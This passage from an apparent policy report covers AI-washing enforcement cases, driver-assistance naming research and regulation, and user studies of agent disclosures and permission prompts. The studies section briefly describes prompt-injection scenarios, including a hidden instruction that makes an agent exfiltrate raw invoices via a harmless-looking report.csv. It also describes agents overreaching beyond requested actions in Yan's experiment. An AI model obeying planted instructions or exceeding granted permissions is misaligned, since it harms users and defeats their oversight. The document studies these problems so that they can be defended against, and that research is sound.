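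Presto began correcting its claims after it learned of the SEC's investigation, and its corrections show how hard it can be to describe autonomy properly, even under pressure. In October 2023 Presto disclosed that remote workers entered, reviewed and corrected orders, but gave no figure. In November it reported that over 70% of orders needed these workers. In December it explained that the 70% applied only to the few locations testing the advanced version, and that most other locations needed workers for 100% of orders. Someone who read only the November filing would still have badly underestimated how many orders needed workers at a typical restaurant.

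The SEC also objected to Presto using phrases such as "our technology" to describe units that ran entirely on another company's AI. It found that Presto had violated company reporting rules and section 17(a)(2) of the Securities Act, which can be violated through negligence alone. Nobody at Presto was formally responsible for checking that its filings were accurate.

In January 2025 Presto agreed to a cease-and-desist order from the SEC without admitting or denying the findings. The D&O Diary, a blog on corporate liability, noted that Presto paid no civil penalty. The SEC took into account Presto's poor finances, its cooperation and the changes it had made to its filings.

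### Air AI and the agent that needed a script

Air AI sold coaching and software to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief*, filed on 25 August 2025, quotes the company's claims that its AI could hold phone conversations of up to 40 minutes and "autonomously take actions across 5,000 plus applications". Air AI said the software could do the whole job of a full-time sales agent and needed no management. Customers paid $15,000 to $30,000 for a package of coaching and software, and typically $25,000 to $100,000 for a licence to use and resell the AI.

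The FTC alleged that some buyers never got access to the AI and that, for others, it often failed to place calls, schedule appointments or take down email addresses. Users had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. One licence holder spent months building an agent to discuss floor plans for a building company. The agent read private parts of its script aloud, hung up on people and invented answers to questions he had not covered. The advertising exaggerated both capability and autonomy, because the software did the job badly and needed far more of its owner's time than "zero management" suggests.

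The case is a weaker precedent on autonomy than its facts suggest. Of the FTC's four counts, two concerned promised earnings and refunds, and a third alleged violations of the Business Opportunity Rule, which governs the sale of ready-made business ventures. Only the fourth covered the claims about the AI itself, along with earnings and refunds. It was brought under the Telemarketing Sales Rule, which prohibits misrepresenting a product's performance or central characteristics. Still, the law firm DLA Piper wrote in *FTC's latest AI-washing case* (2025) that this might be the first consumer protection action over the marketing of agentic AI or over claims about replacing employees.

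Air AI settled with the FTC in March 2026. The FTC announced a proposed $18 million judgment but suspended most of it because the company and its operators could not pay, leaving $50,000 for customers. That is about a quarter of 1% of the roughly $19 million that the FTC alleged the scheme took. The proposed order, which needs a judge's approval, would also ban the operators from selling business opportunities and from misrepresenting any product. No court has decided whether the software did what Air AI claimed.

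### Growth Cave and Cox Media Group

Growth Cave also sold aspiring business owners "AI software" that it claimed would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. According to DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026), the FTC alleged that users had to upload advertisements, set appointments and write messages to customers themselves. The settlement, announced in January 2026, prohibits the sellers from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase its profitability, effectiveness or efficiency. Marketing for a personal agent might use wording similar to "nearly 100%", which is risky if users still have to do most of the work.

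CMG Media, which trades as Cox Media Group, offered small businesses a service called "Active Listening", which was supposed to pick up relevant conversations from people's smart devices and use them to target local advertisements. In May 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with CMG and two smaller marketing firms. According to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026), the companies allegedly collected no voice data and instead resold email lists bought from data brokers. CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two $25,000 each, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. None admitted wrongdoing.

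### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

The FTC has also decided that one of its AI cases went too far. Rytr sold an AI writing tool that could, among other things, draft customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the tool helped people deceive others with fake reviews, and Rytr settled by agreeing to stop offering the feature. Two commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who later became chairman. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the settlement with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy, in *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, describes this as the agency's first step to implement the White House's AI Action Plan, which directed the agency to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

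The argument was about when a company is responsible for deception by its customers. In its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the FTC accepted that a supplier can be liable for giving others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive, and described three situations where this applies:

- The supplier provides false marketing material that a seller then uses on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
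- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.

Rytr had not supplied false marketing material, and its tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a real customer to edit. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the original complaint did not allege that Rytr knew they were using these to deceive people, or that anyone had published them. The FTC also rejected its earlier claim that the service was unfair, because the agency had not shown that consumers were likely to be injured or that any harm outweighed the benefits.

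The decision doesn't protect companies that lie about their own products. In the same order, the FTC wrote that it would continue to act against those who deceive consumers about what their generative AI can do. Frankfurt Kurnit's *No More Rytr's Block* interprets the decision more narrowly, as largely a rejection of liability for neutral tool providers. If a fraudster used the invented assistant to send scam emails, the seller would probably not be liable just because the product could send them. But if the seller gave a phone company a leaflet promising that the assistant "always asks before it buys", and the phone company used the leaflet to sell the assistant, the seller could be liable for the false promise. The FTC used this theory against CMG's two suppliers five months after the Rytr decision, alleging that they had given CMG misleading marketing material.

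### What the cases do for disclosure

Enforcement gives companies a reason to check their claims, but it is slow. Saniger allegedly began misleading investors in the spring of 2019, and the charges came six years later. Air AI had been selling for about two and a half years before the FTC sued. A personal agent could change dozens of times in that period. Presto's case is more encouraging because the investigation led the company to improve its filings more than a year before the SEC issued its order.

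An ordinary buyer can also learn little from these cases. The Nate and Presto cases concerned statements to investors. DLA Piper counted 13 AI-washing cases by the FTC between 2024 and May 2026, and seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. By its earlier count, seven of the first 12 involved business opportunities or coaching. Fleischaker reports more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone, presumably using a broader definition. Fleischaker also thinks scrutiny has intensified, but by DLA Piper's count the FTC filed only one new case in the nine months after its Air AI case.

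One reason for this pattern may be that the telemarketing and business-opportunity rules give the FTC a more direct way to get money for customers. If the FTC alleges only a breach of the FTC Act, DLA Piper explains, it must first win an order in its own administrative process and then bring a second case in federal court to get that money. A personal agent sold by subscription in an app store would normally fall under neither rule, so pursuing a false claim about its autonomy could take the FTC more work and more time. Some sellers also can't pay, as the Air AI settlement shows. A large technology company could pay, and might take the threat more seriously.

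The settlements also don't give other sellers standard wording for describing when an agent acts alone. The Growth Cave order prohibits a type of false claim, but it doesn't require the company to tell buyers which steps they must do themselves. The FTC's final order against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" subscription, is a partial exception. Issued in early 2025, it required the company to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the limits of its legal features, but the warning covered only one product and came after customers had paid for it.

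Because most of these companies settled without admitting anything, courts have also had little chance to decide where exaggeration becomes deception. The cases do show that a "non-intervention" rate should count interventions by anyone, and that a product that needs a prewritten answer for every question isn't autonomous. But a company has to work out for itself what an accurate description would be. Product names, such as Tesla's for its driver-assistance features, raise the same difficulty.

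### Sellers who play down autonomy

So far, the main cases have punished companies for making products sound more autonomous than they were. In response, a cautious lawyer might advise every seller to call its product an "assistant" that "helps", but that wording would understate the autonomy of a product that spends money without asking. Sellers also have a commercial reason to understate autonomy, because some buyers will only connect their email to an agent if they believe it always asks before acting.

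There is a good argument that existing enforcement reaches these sellers too. Section 5 applies to misleading claims in either direction, and in the Air AI complaint the FTC restated that deceptive omissions of material facts break the law. "Never buys anything without your approval" is a factual claim that needs as much evidence as "buys everything for you". The CMG case also shows that the FTC considers what a product would do to people, as well as whether it works. Mondaq's *FTC Says Listening Service Was All Talk* reports the FTC's position that if Active Listening had worked as advertised, collecting voice data without adequate consent would itself have been illegal, and that accepting an app's terms was not enough consent for something so invasive.

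The FTC may also be able to use the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act if the agent is sold as a subscription that renews automatically. The Act requires the seller to disclose all material terms clearly before taking the customer's payment details. In 2021 the FTC used it against MoviePass, a cinema subscription service, for failing to disclose obstacles that stopped subscribers from using the service as advertised. One commissioner dissented, and the company settled, so a court might read the law more narrowly. If courts accept the FTC's reading, the FTC could argue that the agent's power to spend the subscriber's money is a material term, and it could seek financial remedies without first winning an administrative order.

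The opposing argument is that none of these cases concerned a product that did more by itself than its seller admitted. The FTC would probably have to challenge complete silence as unfair, and in the Rytr decision it insisted on facts showing that injury was likely. The assistant's user received the ink she asked for. Unless the assistant bought something she didn't want, she may have no loss that a court would recognize, and the seller could argue that the product was more useful than she expected.

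Playing down autonomy is also harder to detect than exaggerating it. Air AI's customers knew that its software had failed, and they left 78 one-star reviews on Trustpilot and only three positive ones. A customer whose assistant reads more mail than she realises has no reason to complain until something goes wrong. Even exaggeration can go unnoticed. Investors with millions of dollars at stake missed Nate's alleged deception, and the first public doubts came from a news report.

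The FTC could probably act against a false promise such as "always asks before it buys", even though it has mostly pursued claims that overstate a product's autonomy. Acting against a seller who says nothing is much harder under US law than under the UK and EU rules on misleading omissions. Vague reassurances fall somewhere between the two. A seller could defend "You're always in control" as a general boast that no reasonable buyer would take literally, whereas anyone with access to the logs could check whether the assistant always asks. Careful sellers therefore have a reason to choose the vaguer sentence, even though it tells the buyer less.

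## What driver assistance shows about naming a level of automation

Driver assistance shows what can happen when a product's name suggests more autonomy than the product has, because carmakers have sold partial autonomy to the public for over a decade. Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Both names have referred to SAE Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but need a driver to watch the road throughout. Researchers have tested how such names affect drivers, and regulators in several countries have tried to restrict the names.

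### What drivers infer from a name

In 2018 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, asked 2,005 drivers by telephone what they thought would be safe to do while a Level 2 system was on. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, compared the answers for five system names then in use: Autopilot, Super Cruise, ProPILOT Assist, Driving Assistant Plus and Traffic Jam Assist. The drivers heard the names without the brands or any description. Of these drivers, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot on, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. About 6% thought the same of taking a nap, roughly twice the share for the other names.

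The names also misled people about which product allowed hands-free driving. Cadillac's Super Cruise did, while Tesla's Autopilot required drivers to steer from time to time to show that they were paying attention.

*What's In A Name?* (2018), a survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to drive the car by themselves. AAA surveyed 1,003 drivers, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey Finds Names of Automated Driving Systems Causing Confusion*. But AAA grouped the names together, so its figure can't show whether a plainer name would have misled fewer people.

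Many owners overestimate the technology too, even though they know more about their cars than someone who hears a name over the phone. When the IIHS surveyed about 600 regular users in 2022, 53% of those with Super Cruise said they were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for ProPILOT Assist. Super Cruise had the highest share although its name is less suggestive than Autopilot, so a modest name was not enough to keep expectations realistic. Its hands-free design may explain the result, or the kind of person who buys a Cadillac.

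### One system under two names

Surveys record what people believe, but beliefs matter for safety only if they change how people drive. Singer and Jenness (2020) measured both beliefs and driving in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. They recruited 90 people around Washington, DC, who had never driven a car with a Level 2 system. Half learned about a system called "DriveAssist" and half about one called "AutonoDrive". Both names referred to Super Cruise, in the same Cadillac with its logos covered. Within each half, some read a quick-start guide, some watched a video and some went on a demonstration drive.

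The two versions differed in emphasis, though neither contained false information or left out an important safety fact. The DriveAssist guide showed a driver with her hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive guide showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he came to the system's limitations, which he read quickly and in a flat tone.

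After this training, 88 of the 90 correctly said they had to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Their other answers, and their driving over the next 31 miles of motorway, varied with the version they had seen. AAA's *New Research Shows Automaker Marketing May Lead to Overconfidence* reports the figures for beliefs, and Singer and Jenness report those for driving.

| Measure | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
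|---|---|---|
| Would feel more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| Would feel more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
| Believed the system could avoid a car steering into them from the side | 42% | 4% |
| Believed it would slow down for a tight curve by itself | 56% | 27% |
| Share of the drive with hands away from the wheel | 88% | 77% |
| Share of the drive with feet away from the pedals | 70% | 54% |
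| Took more than five seconds to retake control when the system switched off | 23% | 6% |

The driving results are weaker evidence of danger than the participants' beliefs. Super Cruise permits hands-free driving, so taking both hands off the wheel showed confidence but broke no rule. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2020) highlighted the slow takeovers in its summary of the study. But when Singer and Jenness compared the groups using a four-second cut-off chosen in advance, the difference was not statistically significant. The type of training did have a significant effect on takeovers. People who had been on the demonstration drive were the least likely to respond within four seconds, perhaps because they had already watched the system work well.

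Using the system did not correct the mistaken beliefs. In each of the eight situations the researchers described, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident before the drive than the DriveAssist group that the system would avoid a crash. After the drive, the difference was significant in only three, because the DriveAssist group had become more confident. The share of that group who thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. A smooth half-hour on a motorway had given them a good impression of the system without testing its limits.

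The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the name, because the photographs, wording and tone changed with it. One result suggests that people can recognize that a name exaggerates and still be influenced by the marketing around it. After driving, 42% of the AutonoDrive group thought the name made the system sound more capable than it was, but the group overestimated the system more than the DriveAssist group did.

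Singer and Jenness also describe earlier simulator studies that varied what drivers learned about a system, though not its name. In a German experiment, people who read material that encouraged trust in a Level 3 system looked away from the road for longer, responded more slowly when they urgently needed to take over, and were more likely to crash. In another study, 51 people used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car's distance from the one ahead, on three simulated trips. Those who received an exaggerated description of the system started with high trust but finished with the lowest trust of any group. Drivers seem to correct their expectations when they run into a system's limits, and these simulated trips gave them more chance to do so than the Cadillac drive did.

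None of these studies links a system's name to actual crashes. US crash reports can show that a system was on, but not what the driver thought its name meant.

### California's case against Tesla

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers in the state, began investigating Tesla's marketing in 2021. The DMV's *Accusation* (2022) objected to both names and to passages on Tesla's website. One passage described a system "designed to be able to conduct short and long-distance trips" without any action by the person in the driver's seat. Another promised that the car would look at its owner's calendar, drive to the next appointment and park itself. Tesla had also stated in a disclaimer that the current features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The DMV argued that the disclaimer contradicted the names and so did not cure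 the violation.

In 2023 Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech. Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024) reports that at a hearing in June 2024, Tesla's lawyers pointed to the many notices telling drivers to supervise the car. They also argued that "capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates. The administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

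A five-day hearing followed in July 2025, and on 16 December the DMV adopted the judge's proposed decision against Tesla. According to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*, the judge found that Tesla had exploited an ambiguity in the name "Autopilot", because a reasonable person could think that a car on autopilot didn't need their constant attention, but that the name was not unambiguously false. The judge found "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take that name literally, and that the sentence about long trips described its plans. The judge rejected the second argument because Tesla had written the sentence in the present tense.

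The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Customers got no refunds from the case because it had not established a measurable financial loss.

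Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and the DMV announced on 17 February that it would not suspend either licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). Tesla once offered several Autopilot packages but now sells only the supervised system, by subscription for $99 a month, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*.

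Tesla complied, but in a complaint dated 13 February it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order. Tesla said the order "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It argues that the DMV never proved that any consumers were confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

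The AutonoDrive experiment gives some support to Tesla's argument about warnings, since nearly everyone in it understood that they had to pay attention. But it also supports the DMV, because many of the same people believed the car could avoid collisions that it couldn't. A warning can teach drivers that they must pay attention without correcting their beliefs about what the car can do, and someone who thinks the car will avoid a lorry has less reason to follow the warning.

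In a separate case, California customers allege that Tesla misled them by claiming that its cars had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out the orders that let them sue as a class. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges saw too many individual questions about what each buyer had read before the purchase. They did not decide whether Tesla's claim was false, and the case continues. Every buyer sees a product's name, so a lawsuit based on the name alone might avoid those individual questions, as might one based on a disclosure that an app shows to every user and records.

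Tesla has gone further in Europe, where it began calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its websites in October 2026 while it sought approval across the continent, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). TechRadar's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving is dead in the UK and Europe* reports that the change also covers the UK. In April, Dutch regulators had approved a version more restrictive than the American one and stressed that a car with it "is not self-driving". Tesla still uses "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" on its US website.

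### Three rules on names and advertising

The DMV brought its case under general rules against misleading advertisements. California has since adopted a law specifically about names, Senate Bill 1398. It prohibits a carmaker or dealer from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to believe that the car is autonomous, or that the feature does something it doesn't. The seller must also give the buyer a separate notice of what the feature can and can't do. This duty also applies when a software update adds such a feature to a car someone already owns.

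The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government reserve particular words and symbols for vehicles it has authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to use them to market any other vehicle. It also creates a broader offence of marketing a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely and legally.

In March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 crashed seconds after its driver took over from the assistance system, killing three people. China's industry ministry responded the next month by calling in carmakers and telling them not to exaggerate what their driver-assistance systems could do. According to accounts of the meeting, they could no longer advertise these systems with terms such as "autonomous driving" or "smart driving". In August, the ministry and the market regulator published a draft notice that would extend the rule against exaggeration to the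 names of features.

| Rule | How it identifies a bad name | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 1398 | By what a reasonable person would believe | In force since January 2023 |
| UK, Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | By a list of reserved terms, and by the likelihood of confusion | Passed, but the marketing offences are probably not yet in force |
| China, 2025 restrictions | By terms the ministry has ruled out, and a general ban on exaggeration | Carmakers have been under the ministry's instructions since 2025; the rule on names began as a draft |

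The uncertainty about the UK comes from its timetable. When the government consulted in 2025 on which terms to reserve, it planned to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

A list of reserved terms is easier for companies to follow than a test of what a reasonable person would think, because they can check an advertisement against the list before publishing it. Tesla and the DMV, by contrast, spent more than three years arguing about two names. But a seller can avoid the reserved terms by inventing a new one, which is presumably why the UK added the broader offence. The list also depends on the government deciding which vehicles count as self-driving. No authority makes that decision for AI agents, so there are no authorised agents for which a law could reserve the word "autonomous".

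### The lesson about names

People form expectations of an agent from its name and advertising, much as they do with a car, and small print is unlikely to undo those expectations. The DMV's objection to Tesla's disclaimer would also apply to an agent called "Always Asks" whose terms listed when it acts without asking.

But an agent's name can mislead users by overstating or understating its autonomy. Suppose the seller of the invented inbox-and-shopping assistant calls its mail function "Inbox Autopilot" and its buying function "Shopping Helper". Replies wait for approval, so "Inbox Autopilot" is an overstatement, which the user will discover when she finds a pile of unsent drafts. "Shopping Helper" understates what the buying function does. It spends up to £50 on an item without asking, and she may not discover that until her card statement arrives. In a car, the dangerous mistake is to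 overstate the automation, because the driver stops watching. Understating an agent's autonomy can also leave it unwatched, since a user who expects the agent to ask has no reason to check what it has done.

The car rules deal almost entirely with exaggeration, so a regulator that copied them for agents would miss an understated name like "Shopping Helper". A better rule would prohibit any name that would mislead a reasonable person about whether the agent acts without approval. Even that would not affect Muse, Dots or Comet, whose names describe nothing, so their buyers have to rely on the text beside the name.

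Tesla's use of "(Supervised)" in a name works because the driver has to supervise the car whatever the settings. But if the assistant were called "Shopping Agent (Asks First)", the name would become false as soon as the user switched approval off. Unlike a description, a name can't change with the settings, so it shouldn't describe behavior the user can switch off.

### The lesson about levels

Fixed levels are harder to transfer, and they have limits even for cars. Singer and Jenness point out that Autopilot and Super Cruise were both Level 2 but worked differently. Autopilot could change lanes when the driver pressed a button, while Super Cruise left lane changes to the driver. Autopilot checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel, while Super Cruise used a camera to see where the driver was looking. Research on the SAE scale suggests that ordinary people mainly recognise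 its two ends and merge the levels between them.

The levels are still useful for cars because the most important question is whether the driver must keep watching, and one level answers it for a whole journey. No single number could do that for the user of the invented assistant, who needs to check its purchases but not its email drafts.

A car can also check whether its driver is paying attention. If someone using Super Cruise looks away for several seconds, the system starts a series of alerts and, if she never responds, stops the car. An agent can wait for its user to approve an email, but it usually can't tell whether she has read it. Two agents that assign their users the same role could therefore get very different amounts of supervision.

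Changes after the sale are another obstacle to naming an agent's level. A Level 2 car normally stays at Level 2 when its software is updated, but an agent's user can change its autonomy in seconds, and its seller can change it overnight. California's requirement to send a notice after an update is one of the car rules that suits agents. It would rule out vague release notes such as "smarter shopping", though an agent's user would need the notice before the update took effect.

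Authorities also have more power over carmakers than over companies that sell agents. In Europe, a carmaker needs type approval, an authority's check of the design, before it can sell a car. Tesla changed its European branding while waiting for such approvals. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, but California could still threaten the licences that Tesla needed to build and sell cars there. A company that sells an agent generally needs neither an approval nor a licence. The nearest equivalent may be an app store, which can reject a misleading name before anyone downloads the product, but a private company runs it and may sell an agent of its own.

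## Whether disclosure changes the risks people take

Nearly everyone in the AutonoDrive experiment learned that they had to watch the road, yet many still overestimated the car. An accurate statement about an AI agent could also leave users overestimating it. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial of an autonomy label on a consumer agent. The closest evidence comes from experiments with the prompts that agents show before they act, and from older research on phone permissions, browser warnings and labels for connected devices.

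### Six steps from a sentence to a safer user

A disclosure protects a buyer mainly by changing what she does. She has to notice, understand and believe it. She then needs a real alternative, such as a rival product or a safer setting, and has to choose it. That choice must leave her better off. The percentages in this table are invented to show how quickly an effect can shrink. Each applies only to people who got through the previous step.

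| Step | Invented share who get through | Buyers left, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the disclosure | 60% | 600 |
| Understand it | 50% | 300 |
| Believe it | 80% | 240 |
| Have a real alternative | 50% | 120 |
| Act on it | 50% | 60 |
| End up better off | 80% | 48 |

The disclosure helps only 48 buyers in 1,000, even though no single step has a very low success rate. If the seller made the text so prominent that 90% of buyers noticed it, it would still help only 72 in 1,000. For a product with a million buyers, though, 48 in 1,000 is 48,000 people. That could justify the disclosure, since 120 words cost the seller very little, but most buyers would need some other protection.

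Disclosure can reduce risk even when it doesn't improve consumers' understanding. People sometimes obey a warning they don't understand, and a seller may improve a product to avoid having to describe its faults.

### Noticing

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of warning people about an agent. The 303 participants used agents for tasks such as answering email and choosing job candidates, unaware that the researchers had tampered with them. Some participants saw one notice at the start, some saw a reminder beside every reply, and others got an alert that stopped their work when the agent produced something suspicious. Only 24% noticed the opening notice. Participants sensed that something was wrong in 8.6% of cases with the notice, 20% with the reminder and 25% with the alert. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the exact figures are uncertain,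 but the ranking agrees with older research on warnings.

The alert helped most when people could easily check the agent's work. It raised the share who sensed a problem from about 10% to 50% for a web search, but only from about 9% to 15% for email. That is discouraging for the hypothetical inbox-and-shopping assistant, whose user would have to work out whether an email contained a hidden instruction.

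People paid little attention to phone permissions either. In 2012, Android showed users a list of permissions before they installed an app. For *Android Permissions*, Felt and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. A minority understood the permissions reasonably well, but only 3% of the survey group answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

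In 2015, Google changed Android so that apps asked for sensitive permissions while people were using them. *Exploring Decision Making with Android's Runtime Permission Dialogs* (Bonné et al., 2017) reports that 157 people accepted 84% of these requests over six weeks. Asking at the relevant moment therefore seems to prompt some real decisions, although the refusal rate doesn't show whether people refused the right requests.

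Almost nobody reads contract terms. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. If the seller explained the assistant's spending rule only in clause 14, almost no buyers would read it, so the disclosure could hardly change the risks they take.

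### Understanding

An approval prompt can be accurate and still omit what the user needs to know. Suppose someone asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so the user sees no reason to refuse.

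*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts for cases like this on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 actions, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
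| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The combined statement may have helped further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The researchers did not preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. Half the requests were unsafe, which probably made participants more alert than someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand.

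Even so, the result somewhat supports describing an agent's permissions together in one sentence. But people took twice as long to decide with the fullest prompt as with the short description, and they refused slightly more actions that were fine.

Specific labels can convey risks quite well. Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,371 people about a proposed security and privacy label for connected devices, such as smart speakers. Participants generally saw more risk where the label's designers meant them to, for example when a company sold its customers' data. But their willingness to buy didn't always match the risk they saw, partly because some safer features sounded inconvenient.

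### Believing

For *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American users of generative AI. Fourteen chose a tool mainly for its popularity, and ten of those 14 took popularity as a sign of better security and privacy. The companies' own information rarely affected the choice, since participants often found it incomplete or hard to believe. They asked for independent evaluations. The sample is small and most participants used chatbots, but the study suggests that independently checked disclosures would influence people's choices more than the seller's claims alone.

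Many experienced users also doubt whether agents take the actions they claim to take. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 62.6% expressed this doubt. These users should find a log written by ordinary software more convincing than the agent's own account.

A warning can also produce too much trust. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who saw reminders or alerts but missed the tampering often trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". A seller that admits that hidden instructions could redirect its assistant may likewise persuade some buyers that it has the problem under control.

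Notices that say only that AI is involved tend to reduce trust in the person who gives them. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which professors, managers, analysts and others did or didn't disclose that they had used AI for their work. People had less trust in those who disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust was even lower when someone else exposed the use of AI.

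Those experiments tested trust in the person using AI, so they can't be used to predict how buyers would react to a label on an agent. They are more relevant to the landlord who receives an email from his tenant's assistant. If a notice makes him trust the tenant less, she has a reason to leave it out, unless she expects him to find out anyway. The experiments also don't show whether this loss of trust is a mistake. He may be right to be careful with an email his tenant hasn't read.

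### Having somewhere else to go

If every competing agent reads a user's whole inbox, a buyer who objects gains little from being told. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the comparison, commercial products often make users choose between tiresome manual approval and letting an AI model decide.

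*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), an online survey of 289 Americans, found that many would let AI do large parts of a task if a person kept oversight, approval or the final decision. Participants distinguished doing the work from having authority over it.

In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), twenty computer science students used a real agent, OpenClaw, for five tasks in a test environment and then answered questions about control. They rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average for sending an email to a professor was 4.65. They did not respond the same way to checking an assignment before submission, which carried higher stakes, apparently because they could verify the result. Some regretted letting the agent act without a preview even when they rated its work as successful, which the researchers call "delegation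 regret". This suggests that buyers care about more than an agent's error rate.

In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini and colleagues gave 180 people a financial incentive to state honestly how much they would pay for devices. They were willing to pay significantly more for better security and privacy. But the researchers gave them a safer option, with a label that made comparison easy. Someone choosing between real agents might find no safer option, or might have to give up a feature she wanted to get one.

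### What people say and what they approve

The surveys record intentions, which can change when an agent offers to do something useful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared intentions with choices among 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, including email, a trip to the airport and purchases. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

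People in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. People in the third group first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The group with rules blocked about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for the group that decided every action and 54% for the group with the AI reviewer. Yan had expected that rules might give people stronger control. The difference between the rules group and the AI reviewer group was less certain after a statistical correction. People in the rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They approved 133 of the 199 actions that went too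 far and that the agent asked about.

Before the simulation, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle particular examples. In 56 cases, someone in the rules group answered "never" but wrote an "ask" rule covering the same action. When the requests arrived, they approved 24 of the 56.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted every action outside the assigned task as overreach, including a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in all three groups allowed. Participants weren't risking real money or messages, and the study can't show why the rules group approved more. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, although the result was similar in the original randomised sample. Participants felt equally in control under all three designs, which suggests that a user's feeling of control is poor evidence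 that a permission system protects her.

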